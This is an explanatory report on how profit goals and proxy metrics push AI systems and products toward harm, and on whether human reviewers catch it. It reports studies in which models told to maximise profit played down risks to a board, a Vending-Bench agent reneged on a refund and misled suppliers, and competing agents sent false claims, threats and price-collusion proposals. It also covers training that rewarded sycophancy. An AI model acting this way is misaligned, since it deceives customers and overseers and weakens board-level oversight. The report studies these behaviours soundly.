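An instruction can have an effect without any further training. So (2026), in *The Profit Alignment Problem*, tested this by giving eight models a job at a fictional maker of household cleaning products. Each model reviewed one company document and reported what it had found, how serious it was and whether the board should know. The prompts differed only in one paragraph:

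- The control prompts had no such paragraph.
- In the "abstract" condition, it told the model that its primary objective was to maximise the company's profitability. It added that the company would judge the model on neither escalating routine matters nor missing serious risks.
- In the "balanced" condition, it also described the costs of both mistakes.

None of the prompts told a model to play down a risk.

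The three documents were deliberately ambiguous, and each contained reassurance from an employee with relevant expertise. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the threshold for telling the board was five. In another, a factory's third shift worked 20% of the hours but had 7 of the 12 near-misses, which a manager attributed to better reporting. The third concerned a bathroom cleaning product whose eye-irritation score was above or below the limit for a warning label depending on whether the mean or the median was used. Across 3,600 trials, So tested each combination of document, prompt and model 50 times.

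Under the abstract instruction, models accepted the reassurance without flagging the problem 6.8 percentage points more often than in the control condition, and they recommended telling the board in 60.5% of cases, down from 74.4%. Under the balanced instruction, they accepted the reassurance 5.4 points more often and recommended telling the board in 66.0% of cases. The models also rated the same problems as less severe, sometimes choosing "low", which they almost never did without the instruction.

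The models acknowledged the risks in more than 99% of their written reasoning under every condition, but their use of financial arguments changed. In the control condition, 56.0% of the reasoning cited financial considerations in favour of escalating, for example because liability would cost more than an investigation. This fell to 46.1% under the abstract instruction, while the share that used financial considerations to dismiss the problem rose from 24.2% to 36.1%. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer, but this doesn't affect the results for the recommendations to the board.

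The effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. OpenAI's o4-mini accepted the reassurance 20.7 points more often under the abstract instruction, and xAI's Grok 3 Mini over 15 points more often. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model hardly changed. In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned for longer. All eight models date from 2025, so the effects may differ in size in newer models, but the variation shows that a profit instruction does not always have this effect.

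In the first of two controls, So removed the sentences about escalating correctly and tested different objectives on four of the models, over 3,240 trials. The profit objective alone still raised acceptance by 8.3 points, while a safety objective changed it by 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the second, So repeated the test in five other industries, including healthcare and telecoms. Acceptance rose by an average of 12.0 points, although only two of the five showed a significant effect on their own.

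According to So, the direction of the objective drives the result. The first control only partly fits that conclusion. "Sound business judgment" raised acceptance by 7.2 points, and "reasonable diligence" raised it by 6.1, just short of significance. Neither phrase mentions profit, and "reasonable diligence" might be expected to make a reviewer more careful. If models followed the direction of the objective, the safety objective should also have made them less accepting, but it did not. Alternatively, any general business goal may draw attention away from the company's written policies, which called for worrying trends to be escalated. A company would get fewer warnings under either explanation, but under the second, wording the goal more carefully might not help. When safety was added to the profit objective, acceptance still rose by 6.4 points, again just short of significance.

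The experiment shows that one ordinary sentence about profit can reduce how much a board hears about borderline problems. It can't show that the models became worse at the job, because the right answer was deliberately left unclear. With four accidents and a threshold of five, not telling the board is defensible. On clear hazards, such as an immediate fire risk, every model raised the alarm whatever its instructions.

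### Agents that run a business

Longer tests require the agent to carry out a plan as well as assess information. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages a vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500, orders stock by email and sets the prices. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had set a record, with an average final balance of about $8,000. The model promised a customer a refund and then deliberately did not pay it, and it misled suppliers to get lower prices. Its prompt told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, a stronger instruction than any in So's prompts. Andon Labs also saw signs that the model had identified the setting as a simulation.

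*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied a competitive version, in which usually four agents run rival machines at the same location. The agents had instructions to operate profitably but no guidance about honesty or collusion. The researchers collected all 2,583 emails between agents from 20 simulated years involving 13 models. A language model classified each email, and a program checked claims about matters such as stock and past prices against the simulator's records.

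Li and colleagues labelled 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning that each contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. Such emails appeared in every simulated year, and about three-quarters of the individual agents sent at least one. False claims were the most common kind. In one example of collusion, Claude Opus 4.6 emailed a rival run by Gemini 3 Pro to suggest that they align their prices, with water at $3.00. The researchers count such a proposal whether or not the rival accepts it, as competition law often does.

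Misaligned emails were linked more to an agent's circumstances than to its ability. An agent that had received a misaligned email had 1.65 times the odds of replying with one, and an agent short of stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending one. More capable models were no more likely to send them, and the researchers found no evidence that they targeted weaker rivals. These are only associations within the simulation, because the researchers did not randomly vary stock levels or replies.

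Every agent in these simulations had a profit goal, so we can't tell from the 12.6% how much the goal contributed. The same agents might have made false claims about their stock while running a charity, because language models also make mistakes. So's comparison of results with and without the instruction is better for isolating the effect of the goal, while the vending simulations show what models do when deception is useful.

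In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs got a less sinister result when they let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account, describes how employees talked the model into discounts and how it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. The model's goal was to make a profit, but its habit of pleasing whoever was asking outweighed that goal, and the shop lost money.

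### Assistants that do not push for a sale

General chatbots also seem not to try to close a sale unless somebody asks them to. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, searched old conversations with OpenAI's models for requests such as "which should I buy" and found 279. Sixty-three of the first replies used the language of recommendation, but none of the replies contained a phrase that moved towards a transaction, such as "add to cart" or "request a quote". Such phrases were also absent from a narrower set of 56 conversations where the user clearly intended to buy something.

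A later sample of answers from GPT-5.4 suggests that the user's wording matters. Sales phrases appeared in about 10% of answers when the question mentioned buying or booking, and in none when it asked for a recommendation. The results come from searches for particular words, so they could miss persuasion that was worded differently, and the later questions came from companies monitoring their brands, not from shoppers. Still, the results suggest that ordinary assistants are not already behaving like salespeople.

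Tannenbaum then tested an instruction to sell. He gave GPT-5-nano, a small model, invented products and a customer's requirements, and told it to act either as a truthful general assistant or as a responsible sales representative. Technical limits left only five complete pairs of answers. The model proposed a concrete next step in all five answers as a sales representative and in two as a general assistant. In each role, it named the right product without contradicting itself in three of the five answers. Offers it could not carry out, such as holding a venue or shipping a cable, rose from two as a general assistant to four as a sales representative.

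In one case, a customer needed an office but might outgrow it after six months. The sales version recommended a 24-month contract because the monthly price was lower. The general version listed the trade-offs without choosing, which was unhelpful but would not have tied the customer to an unsuitable lease. Five pairs are far too few for a reliable rate, and the difference in next steps was not statistically significant. They do illustrate a risk, because a sentence in the prompt changed how hard the model pushed for a sale but did not make it better at matching the customer with the product.

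Tannenbaum's firm has commercial ties to Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. He cites his own separate randomised field study of visitors to 100 websites. Among visitors who engaged with an agent, Javo converted 21.6% more into customers than a leading general model with the same tools. If the result is right, commercial training increases sales to real people by much more than El and Zou could show, but Tannenbaum has an interest in that result. The study reportedly checked for unsupported claims, returns and complaints, but his summary gives no figures for them, so it is unclear whether the extra customers were pleased with what they bought.

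### What simulated buyers cannot show

The simulation ends when the simulated customer makes a choice. The customer never receives the watch case and discovers that it isn't silicone, so it cannot send the case back, write a bad review or buy from another seller next time. In Beale and colleagues' terms, the simulation measures the apparent return and leaves out every later cost. It therefore resembles a short sales test fairly well but is a poor guide to whether deception is profitable. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could check claims against outside knowledge and penalise made-up ones, which might reduce the effect.

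Simulated customers may also have different preferences from people. Language models tend to favour text in a style like their own, even when playing a customer. To check one result, El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of product descriptions, one by the untrained Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation.

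This is good evidence that the training made the descriptions more appealing to people, but it doesn't show that the misleading ones were more appealing. Only about 2.6% of pitches contained misrepresentation, so a sample of 49 products would include one or two cases, and almost all of the improvement must have come from pitches that GPT-4o considered acceptable. Also, no one spent any money. Meta's test of AdLlama involved real customers but counted clicks, so it could not show whether more persuasive ads were less truthful either.

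Experiments with simulated users can also miss harm, because researchers decide in advance how those users can be harmed. The people in Anthropic's study who regretted sending a message had relationships outside the conversation, while the personas in sales experiments have nothing similar to lose. The evidence from real users is therefore stronger for approval than for sales. People do rate flattering and sometimes harmful conversations highly, but the experiments that link training on sales to dishonesty rely on simulated buyers.

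El and Zou point out that this weakness will matter less if people start to delegate their shopping to AI assistants. A model that writes pitches for another model would then be training on the kind of customer it sells to. But those assistants may overpay. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study, the buyer was an untrained model with access to its own limit, and on average it still paid the trained seller more than the goods were worth to it.

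## Why is human review proposed, and can reviewers see the harm?

The simulated customers who bought the "silicone" watch case could not tell that the product description never mentioned silicone. A person comparing the pitch with the description could spot the invention in seconds. Human review means inspection by people who can change or stop an option before or after it reaches users. The basic case for it is that reviewers can object to problems that nobody thought to measure. For example, a reviewer can see that "Your friends are ahead of you" is false for a user with no friends on the app, even without a measure of honesty.

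### Inspecting the top of the list

Reviewers can't read every option that an optimiser considers. Beale and colleagues suggest ranking a large sample of options by apparent return and having people inspect only the highest, because harmful options concentrate there. Suppose an insurer's system is choosing among 10,000 pricing rules, of which 5% discriminate. A random hundred would contain about five discriminatory rules. If the unethical odds ratio is 17, the top hundred would contain about 47.

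The inspection also gives a rough estimate of how common harmful options are overall. If a share p of the inspected options is harmful and the odds ratio is R, the share among all options is about

p / ((1 − p)R + p)

With p = 0.47 and R = 17, this comes to 5%. Beale and colleagues warn against trusting the precision of such estimates. The inspection is more useful for showing where the problems come from, so that engineers can change the search. If they only removed the 47 rules by hand, the system could still find others like them. The procedure assumes that reviewers can tell a harmful rule from a harmless one by inspecting it carefully.

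### Changing the proxy as things change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about ever-falling utility applies to a fixed proxy. They also extend the model so that the designer checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the machine off.

At each check, the designer should include in the proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the value of a small increase in an attribute divided by the resources that increase uses. In the content feed described earlier, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). Revenue and engagement quality start at 1, so each has a sensitivity of 0.5. Diversity and well-being start at 7, so each has a sensitivity of about 0.07. The designer should therefore start by maximising revenue and engagement quality, and stop when all four attributes reach 5, where their sensitivities are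 equal. If the designer doesn't check until revenue and engagement quality have reached 6, diversity and well-being will have fallen to about 3.7, and the designer should switch the proxy to those two.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method yields steady improvement under certain conditions. The machine must not waste resources, so it may reduce well-being only as far as this helps it raise something in the proxy. Without that assumption, it could destroy a great deal of well-being for a small gain in revenue, and in the worst case the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The machine must also make changes slowly relative to the time between checks. A platform that adopts hundreds of winning changes between quarterly reviews could easily break this condition. The designer must also know the state of well-being, even though it was left out of the proxy because it was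 too hard to measure.

### Supervisors' judgement in pay

Economists have studied the same remedy in the workplace. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) analysed how a supervisor's judgement can correct a distorted measure of performance. Their 1993 working paper describes how Sears, an American retailer, paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary work, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, paid its workers partly by the number of items they produced. But about half their pay came from a yearly bonus that depended on a supervisor's rating of qualities such as dependability and cooperation.

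In one version of Baker and colleagues' model, effort raises the measured result m times as much as it helps the firm. The worker knows m, which averages 1. If the firm pays only for the measured result, its best bonus is the one it would pay on a perfect measure, divided by (1 + the variance of m). With a variance of 1, the firm should halve the bonus, accepting weaker effort in return for less gaming. A supervisor who can observe m afterwards can do better by dividing the perfect-measure bonus by m instead. When effort raises the measure twice as much as it helps the firm, the supervisor pays half as much for each measured unit, so the worker gains nothing extra from the inflated measure.

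No court can enforce a bonus that depends on a supervisor's judgement, so a firm will pay it only if its workers' trust is worth more than the money it would save by breaking its promise. Baker and colleagues show that a good enough objective measure can make such promises unsustainable, because the firm could break them and use the measure instead. By analogy, a company whose metric predicts profit well has less to lose by ignoring its reviewers.

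The supervisor in this model corrects for damage to the firm. Sears's mechanics hurt its reputation, which gave Sears a reason to intervene, but by the same logic StubHub would have no reason to reject hidden fees that raised revenue. Beale and colleagues likewise consider penalties the company will pay, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's designer acts on the designer's own values. These are therefore good arguments for using review to close the measurement gap. Review can close the incentive gap only if the reviewers care about users and the company lets them act on that concern.

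### Different jobs with the same name

Before a launch, a product reviewer inspects a new feature or the winning version from a test. The reviewer can compare its page with a clearer one, but can't tell from the page how many people will misread it.

Language models need a different kind of inspection because they produce new text for every user. Before release, companies have experts test a model by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. The experts see only a tiny part of what the model can do, and they may not resemble the users it harms. Williams and colleagues' model manipulated only the 2% of simulated users who rewarded manipulation, so an expert testing it might have found little wrong.

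Sampling conversations after launch shows how a system behaves with real users, but finding rare harms requires large samples. In Anthropic's study, severe risks of false belief appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. A reviewer would have to read a random sample of about 3,900 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This review also happens only after users have had the conversations.

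Some companies also pay people to rate a model's answers and then train the model on the ratings, which makes the raters' approval the proxy objective. Researchers have found that this training can raise approval without raising correctness. If raters share a weakness, such as the liking for flattery that users have shown, training will teach the model to exploit it. A product reviewer who falls for a misleading page, by contrast, lets only that page through. But product review can start to work the same way if a team keeps redrafting a rejected page until somebody approves it.

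### What reviewers need

Review can work only if the harm is visible in what reviewers inspect. A screenshot shows pale grey print, but discrimination in prices may appear only when somebody compares thousands of quotes. If each review took half an hour, 10,000 tests a year would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time reviewers, and 100,000 tests would take about thirty. A large platform could afford that, but it could not afford to have people look at every feed its ranking model assembles, so reviewers would have to judge the ranking formula and a sample of the results.

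Reviewers also need to be independent, since someone whose bonus depends on sign-ups has a reason to approve the grey page. And they need the power to stop a launch, because a company can overrule a reviewer who can only give advice.

### How much harm gets through

Suppose reviewers have all of this and are good at their job. A company sends them 1,000 winning versions, each with a 47% chance of being harmful, as in the earlier example with an odds ratio of 17. They reject 80% of the roughly 470 harmful versions and 5% of the roughly 530 harmless ones, which leaves about 94 harmful versions and 503 harmless ones. The company launches these 597 versions, and about 16% of them are harmful.

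That is much better than 47%, but only 5% of the original options were harmful, so the company still launches harmful ones about three times as often as it would by picking at random without review. To get back to 5%, the reviewers would have to catch about 94% of the harmful versions.

The 94 versions that get through also differ from the original 470 because they contain the harms that these reviewers miss. A second review of the same quality would cut the harmful share to about 4% if the misses were random lapses of attention, but the share would stay at about 16% if the reviewers don't recognise a certain kind of harm. A team that learns what reviewers reject may also start to submit more versions of the kind reviewers miss, even if nobody intends to deceive them.

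### Do people notice deceptive designs?

The 80% in this example is an assumption, and ordinary users do far worse. In an online experiment published in 2020, researchers showed 589 people 30-second videos of three mobile apps, two with deceptive designs and one without. Asked whether they had noticed any malicious design in the two deceptive apps, people answered "no" 55% of the time, "not sure" 20% and "yes" 25%. Only 14% said yes for a shopping app that added insurance to the order by default, compared with about 5% for the harmless app.

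Before hearing the question, 366 participants had commented on the apps, and only 7% of them had mentioned anything deceptive. The researchers had also found deceptive designs in 95% of 240 popular apps, and some participants explained that such designs were now so common that they seemed normal. Product reviewers may also come to see these designs as normal, since they spend their days looking at apps.

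People are better at spotting deceptive designs when they know what to look for. In a British survey, 406 people looked at ten interfaces and tried to identify anything that might influence their behaviour. Nine of the interfaces contained deceptive designs, and 59% of participants correctly identified at least five. Success varied widely by design. A message about high demand and limited time was obvious to 84%, but only 14% fully identified the problem with a screen that bundled several consents together. About half noticed autoplay. After an explanation, participants rated autoplay as both the design most likely to influence them and the most acceptable. A reviewer who also found autoplay acceptable would approve it even after noticing it.

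*A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise* (2025) also found that users could not reliably recognise deceptive designs on social media. Participants could distinguish tasks with deceptive designs from tasks without them, but their ratings of the specific deceptive characteristics stayed close to neutral. People with and without ADHD recognised the designs about equally well.

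Participants in these studies were users, who often had less than a minute to look. Professional reviewers have more time, can compare alternative designs and may have complaint data, so 25% would be too low an estimate of their detection rate. The differences in detection rates between designs are probably more relevant to product review, because they suggest which harms will remain after reviewers remove the obvious ones.

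The same problem appears in cars. In *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces*, MohajerAnsari, Aideyan and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people with backgrounds in design, privacy or car security to inspect dashboard software from four manufacturers. They made 65 observations of 17 kinds of deceptive design. On one Honda screen, for example, a driver who turned off data sharing also lost automatic crash notification. Seven of the 17 kinds appeared in only one observation, so a smaller team could easily have missed them.

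In two further experiments, with 100 and 49 participants, people were less suspicious of subtler designs. The 49 participants rated car interfaces slightly more favourably than shopping sites at first, but most of that difference disappeared after a short tutorial on deceptive design. Training can change how people judge an interface, but the experiment measured attitudes, not whether anyone would block a launch.

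### How well do experts do?

Experts can perform much better when the harm fits a known category. For *AI Watchdog* (2026), two researchers independently read 150 chatbot replies, 51 of which followed a script for one of five kinds of manipulation. Each researcher recognised 45 of the 51 and wrongly flagged two of the 99 neutral replies. Both recognised the same 40 scripted replies, so rejecting every reply that either researcher flagged would have missed only one scripted reply and wrongly rejected four neutral ones.

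The table applies these detection rates to the 1,000 winning versions from the earlier example.

| Who reviews | Harmful versions rejected | Harmless versions rejected | Harmful share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| Ordinary viewers of app videos | 25% | 5% | 41% |
| Reviewers in the earlier example | 80% | 5% | 16% |
| One *AI Watchdog* researcher | 88% | 2% | 10% |
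| Two *AI Watchdog* researchers, either of whom can reject | 98% | 4% | 2% |

The last two rows are close to a best case because the researchers knew the five categories and were looking for short, scripted examples. Two reviewers might both miss a new kind of harm, and then the second would add nothing.

Experts agree less when the categories are vague. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down* (2026), three researchers checked language models' replies during creative work for unwanted habits. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.63 for policing the user's tone but only 0.11 for sycophancy. The 0.11 exaggerates their disagreement, because they saw sycophancy almost everywhere, and the statistic can be low even when raters mostly agree if nearly every answer is "yes". *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User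 Interfaces* (2026) reports agreement of 0.31 among people with design backgrounds who judged pairs of websites for ease of use. They were not judging harm, but product reviewers often face similar matters of taste.

Discussion seems to help reviewers agree. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026), annotators inspected the websites of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Their agreement was 0.52 on the first 20 and rose to 0.74 on the next set, after they had discussed why they disagreed. A company could do the same with its reviewers, but they could agree and still be wrong, and people who have learned to judge alike may miss the same things.

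### Do people improve on an AI's decisions?

Reviewers increasingly work with software that gives its own verdict. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people, an AI and the two together performed the same task. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

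The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people classified images of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. For fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference on average.

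These findings apply most directly to a company that gives its reviewers an automated detector of deceptive pages. They apply less to someone reviewing the output of a sales optimiser, which does not assess harm and so gives the reviewer no assessment to accept or reject. People should be the better judges in that case, if they can recognise the harm. The experiments also measured outcomes such as accuracy, whereas reviewers often have to decide how much harm is acceptable.

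The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which the reviewers' values also mattered. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that tested whether they repaid money. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

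One group decided without help. A second got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, but people followed it as often as others followed the fair AI, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people overrode its advice to suit their own preferences.

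Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals followed the AI's advice 55% of the time. Someone choosing between two applicants by tossing a coin would follow it half the time, so the professionals were not simply obeying. But their disagreements with the AI did not correct its bias. In later interviews and workshops with a few of the participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

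A product reviewer with a sales target would face a similar conflict of interest, so that part of the experiment applies well to product review. The task differs, because someone choosing between two applicants doesn't see the overall pattern. A reviewer who saw the results of all the choices together could notice that men were chosen more often.

Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the promise of oversight can make a faulty system seem acceptable. He wanted agencies to show that their proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it. A company could meet the same demand by slipping versions known to be harmful into the review queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

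### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, law enforcement and health care. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains that an overseer's job includes detecting discriminatory outcomes as well as errors.

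This requirement was due to apply from August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed it, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

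It may be hard to tell whether a company's overseers are doing their job. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proving automation bias, or undue reliance on a machine, requires some idea of what the right decision would have been. In hiring, people disagree about what counts as fair, and the law doesn't make clear whether an employer's overseer must accept the developer's definition. The paper argues that expert testimony seems to be the only workable way to prove the bias for now.

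Most of the systems described so far fall outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes life and health insurance pricing, but not motor insurance pricing, notifications, subscription pages or the ranking of social media feeds.

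## What happens when reviewers object to a profitable feature?

A reviewer who recognises a harmful feature still has to persuade someone with the power to stop it. According to the FTC, Amazon employees warned their leaders for years about accidental Prime sign-ups without getting the pages fixed. Lawsuits, leaks and companies' own accounts describe several more disputes over features that did well on a metric. In one, the company has since admitted it made the wrong decision.

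### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, so this case is unusually well documented. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that this signal and other changes had each looked useful alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

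OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and tested a handful of them on some ChatGPT users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day. The New York Times article, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, also reports that return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI, although tracking use so closely had been controversial there in early 2023.

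OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, which it calls a "vibe check". Some testers thought the new version, HH, felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with extravagant praise.

The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal launch review, which would then have missed the reviewers' most useful observation.

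OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so the managers had to weigh the testers' impressions against good scores and a favourable A/B test. They launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and it reached everyone by Friday 25 April. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

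OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had admitted relying too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Judging by the ratings that Claude's users gave, that change would probably catch only some of the harm. In its second account, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and, more importantly, treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. Managers still have to be willing to use this rule against a version that users like.

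The rollback did not remove all the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. In court, it denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death and said the chatbot had directed him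 more than 100 times to seek help.

HH can't explain most of these cases. It was available for only a few days, and Raine died before its release. A crisis during a conversation also doesn't show that the conversation caused it. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but some of them would have had these symptoms without a chatbot. Even if ChatGPT caused some of the crises, a harm this rare would hardly change the average result of an A/B test.

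In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating model that outside experts considered safer but some users found cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. An accompanying memo included a goal to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and argues that people return because ChatGPT is useful.

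The flattery in April drew such loud complaints that OpenAI had its own reasons to remove it, so the failure was largely in measurement. By October the company believed it was losing users because of a safer model, which put safety in conflict with its incentive to keep them. Better tests for sycophancy would help OpenAI see that conflict but would not resolve it.

### Instagram's cosmetic-surgery filters

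By late 2019, Instagram had temporarily banned photo filters that imitate the effects of cosmetic surgery, and its executives were discussing whether to keep the ban. Vishal Shah, the vice-president of product, wrote in an email that he favoured a ban but recognised that it would affect Instagram's usage figures, because so many of its young users used the camera. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) quotes this email and many others in its lawsuit against Meta, Instagram's owner.

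In November 2019, Margaret Gould Stewart, Meta's vice-president of product design, had proposed making the filter ban permanent. Her colleagues supported her unanimously until another executive mentioned that Mark Zuckerberg might want to review the decision, because he questioned whether the filters did real harm. Karina Newton, Instagram's head of policy, replied that teenage girls were by far the main users and that the outside experts were "nearly unanimous on the harm". A briefing paper for Zuckerberg described consultations with 21 independent experts, who generally agreed that the filters were a cause for concern, especially for women, young people and anyone with a history of mental health problems.

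Zuckerberg was due to discuss the proposal on 2 April 2020. According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, he cancelled the meeting and then vetoed the ban, dismissing the concerns as "paternalistic". He ordered staff by email to lift the temporary ban, writing that there was clear demand for the filters and that he had seen no data suggesting they were harmful. Stewart replied that she would support his decision but added, for the record, "I don't think it's the right call given the risks".

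Meta still prohibited filters that openly promoted cosmetic surgery, and it stopped recommending the others to users. The Jerusalem Post reports that emails shown at a trial in Los Angeles in 2026 described this option as "a notable well-being risk" with less effect on growth than a ban. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, had warned that critics would rightly accuse the company of putting growth before responsibility if it lifted the ban. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that he had been trying to balance all the considerations and that he agreed with the final decision.

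Zuckerberg defended the decision on grounds of free expression. *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* (Lee, 2026) describes a deposition in which he spoke of the pressure to restrict how people express themselves and said the anecdotal examples had not convinced him that the filters would be harmful. At the Los Angeles trial, he told the court that he had a "high bar" for blocking such tools (Education Week, 2026). The opposing lawyer replied that all 18 outside experts Meta consulted had raised concerns, though the briefing paper gives the number as 21. The plaintiff said the filters had contributed to her distorted view of her body (Fortune, 2026).

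The experts' agreement does not settle whether Zuckerberg was wrong about the data, because experts can agree that a harm is likely before anyone has measured it. The teams that wanted to keep the ban also wanted more data on harm to teenage girls. Zuckerberg wanted clear evidence of harm before he restricted a popular tool, whereas the reviewers wanted to withhold it from a vulnerable group until they knew more. A company that requires evidence of harm also has to collect it, or it will keep every popular feature whose effects nobody has studied.

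In response to the Massachusetts lawsuit as a whole, Meta said the state had used "selective quotes from hand-picked documents" (Kindelan, 2023, *Lawsuit claims Mark Zuckerberg allegedly ignored warnings about Instagram's impact*). In August 2026, more than six years after the veto, Meta agreed to disable the filters for teenagers as part of a settlement with a large group of states (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026, *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes*). The settlement still needed a court's approval when the states announced it.

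### A case where the company had run the test

Better data might not have changed the decision on the filters. In a project called Daisy, Instagram tested hiding the number of likes on posts. One version hid the counts on everyone's posts except the user's own. Another left them visible on the posts of very popular accounts. According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, both reduced users' negative comparisons of themselves with others. The first version worked better, and its effect grew over time.

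In October 2020, Meta's researchers recommended hiding like counts. The company left them visible but let users hide them. Massachusetts alleges that Meta did so to protect time spent, retention and revenue, and quotes an internal reference to "non-trivial revenue impacts". Researchers had warned that an optional setting would achieve little. Only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they were visible by default, whereas 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

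Instagram publicly explained that hiding the counts had helped some people and annoyed others. Its own figures give that explanation some support, since if 35% left the counts hidden, the other 65% turned them back on. But wanting to see a number does not show that seeing it does people good. Kleinberg and colleagues' example of a party guest who finishes the crisps illustrates the same point. Social comparison is also only one part of well-being, so the test could not show how much teenagers' mental health would improve. It did show that Meta had an effective way to reduce one harm, but Meta chose a version that its researchers expected to be ineffective. The 2026 settlement would require Meta to disable like counts on teenagers' own posts.

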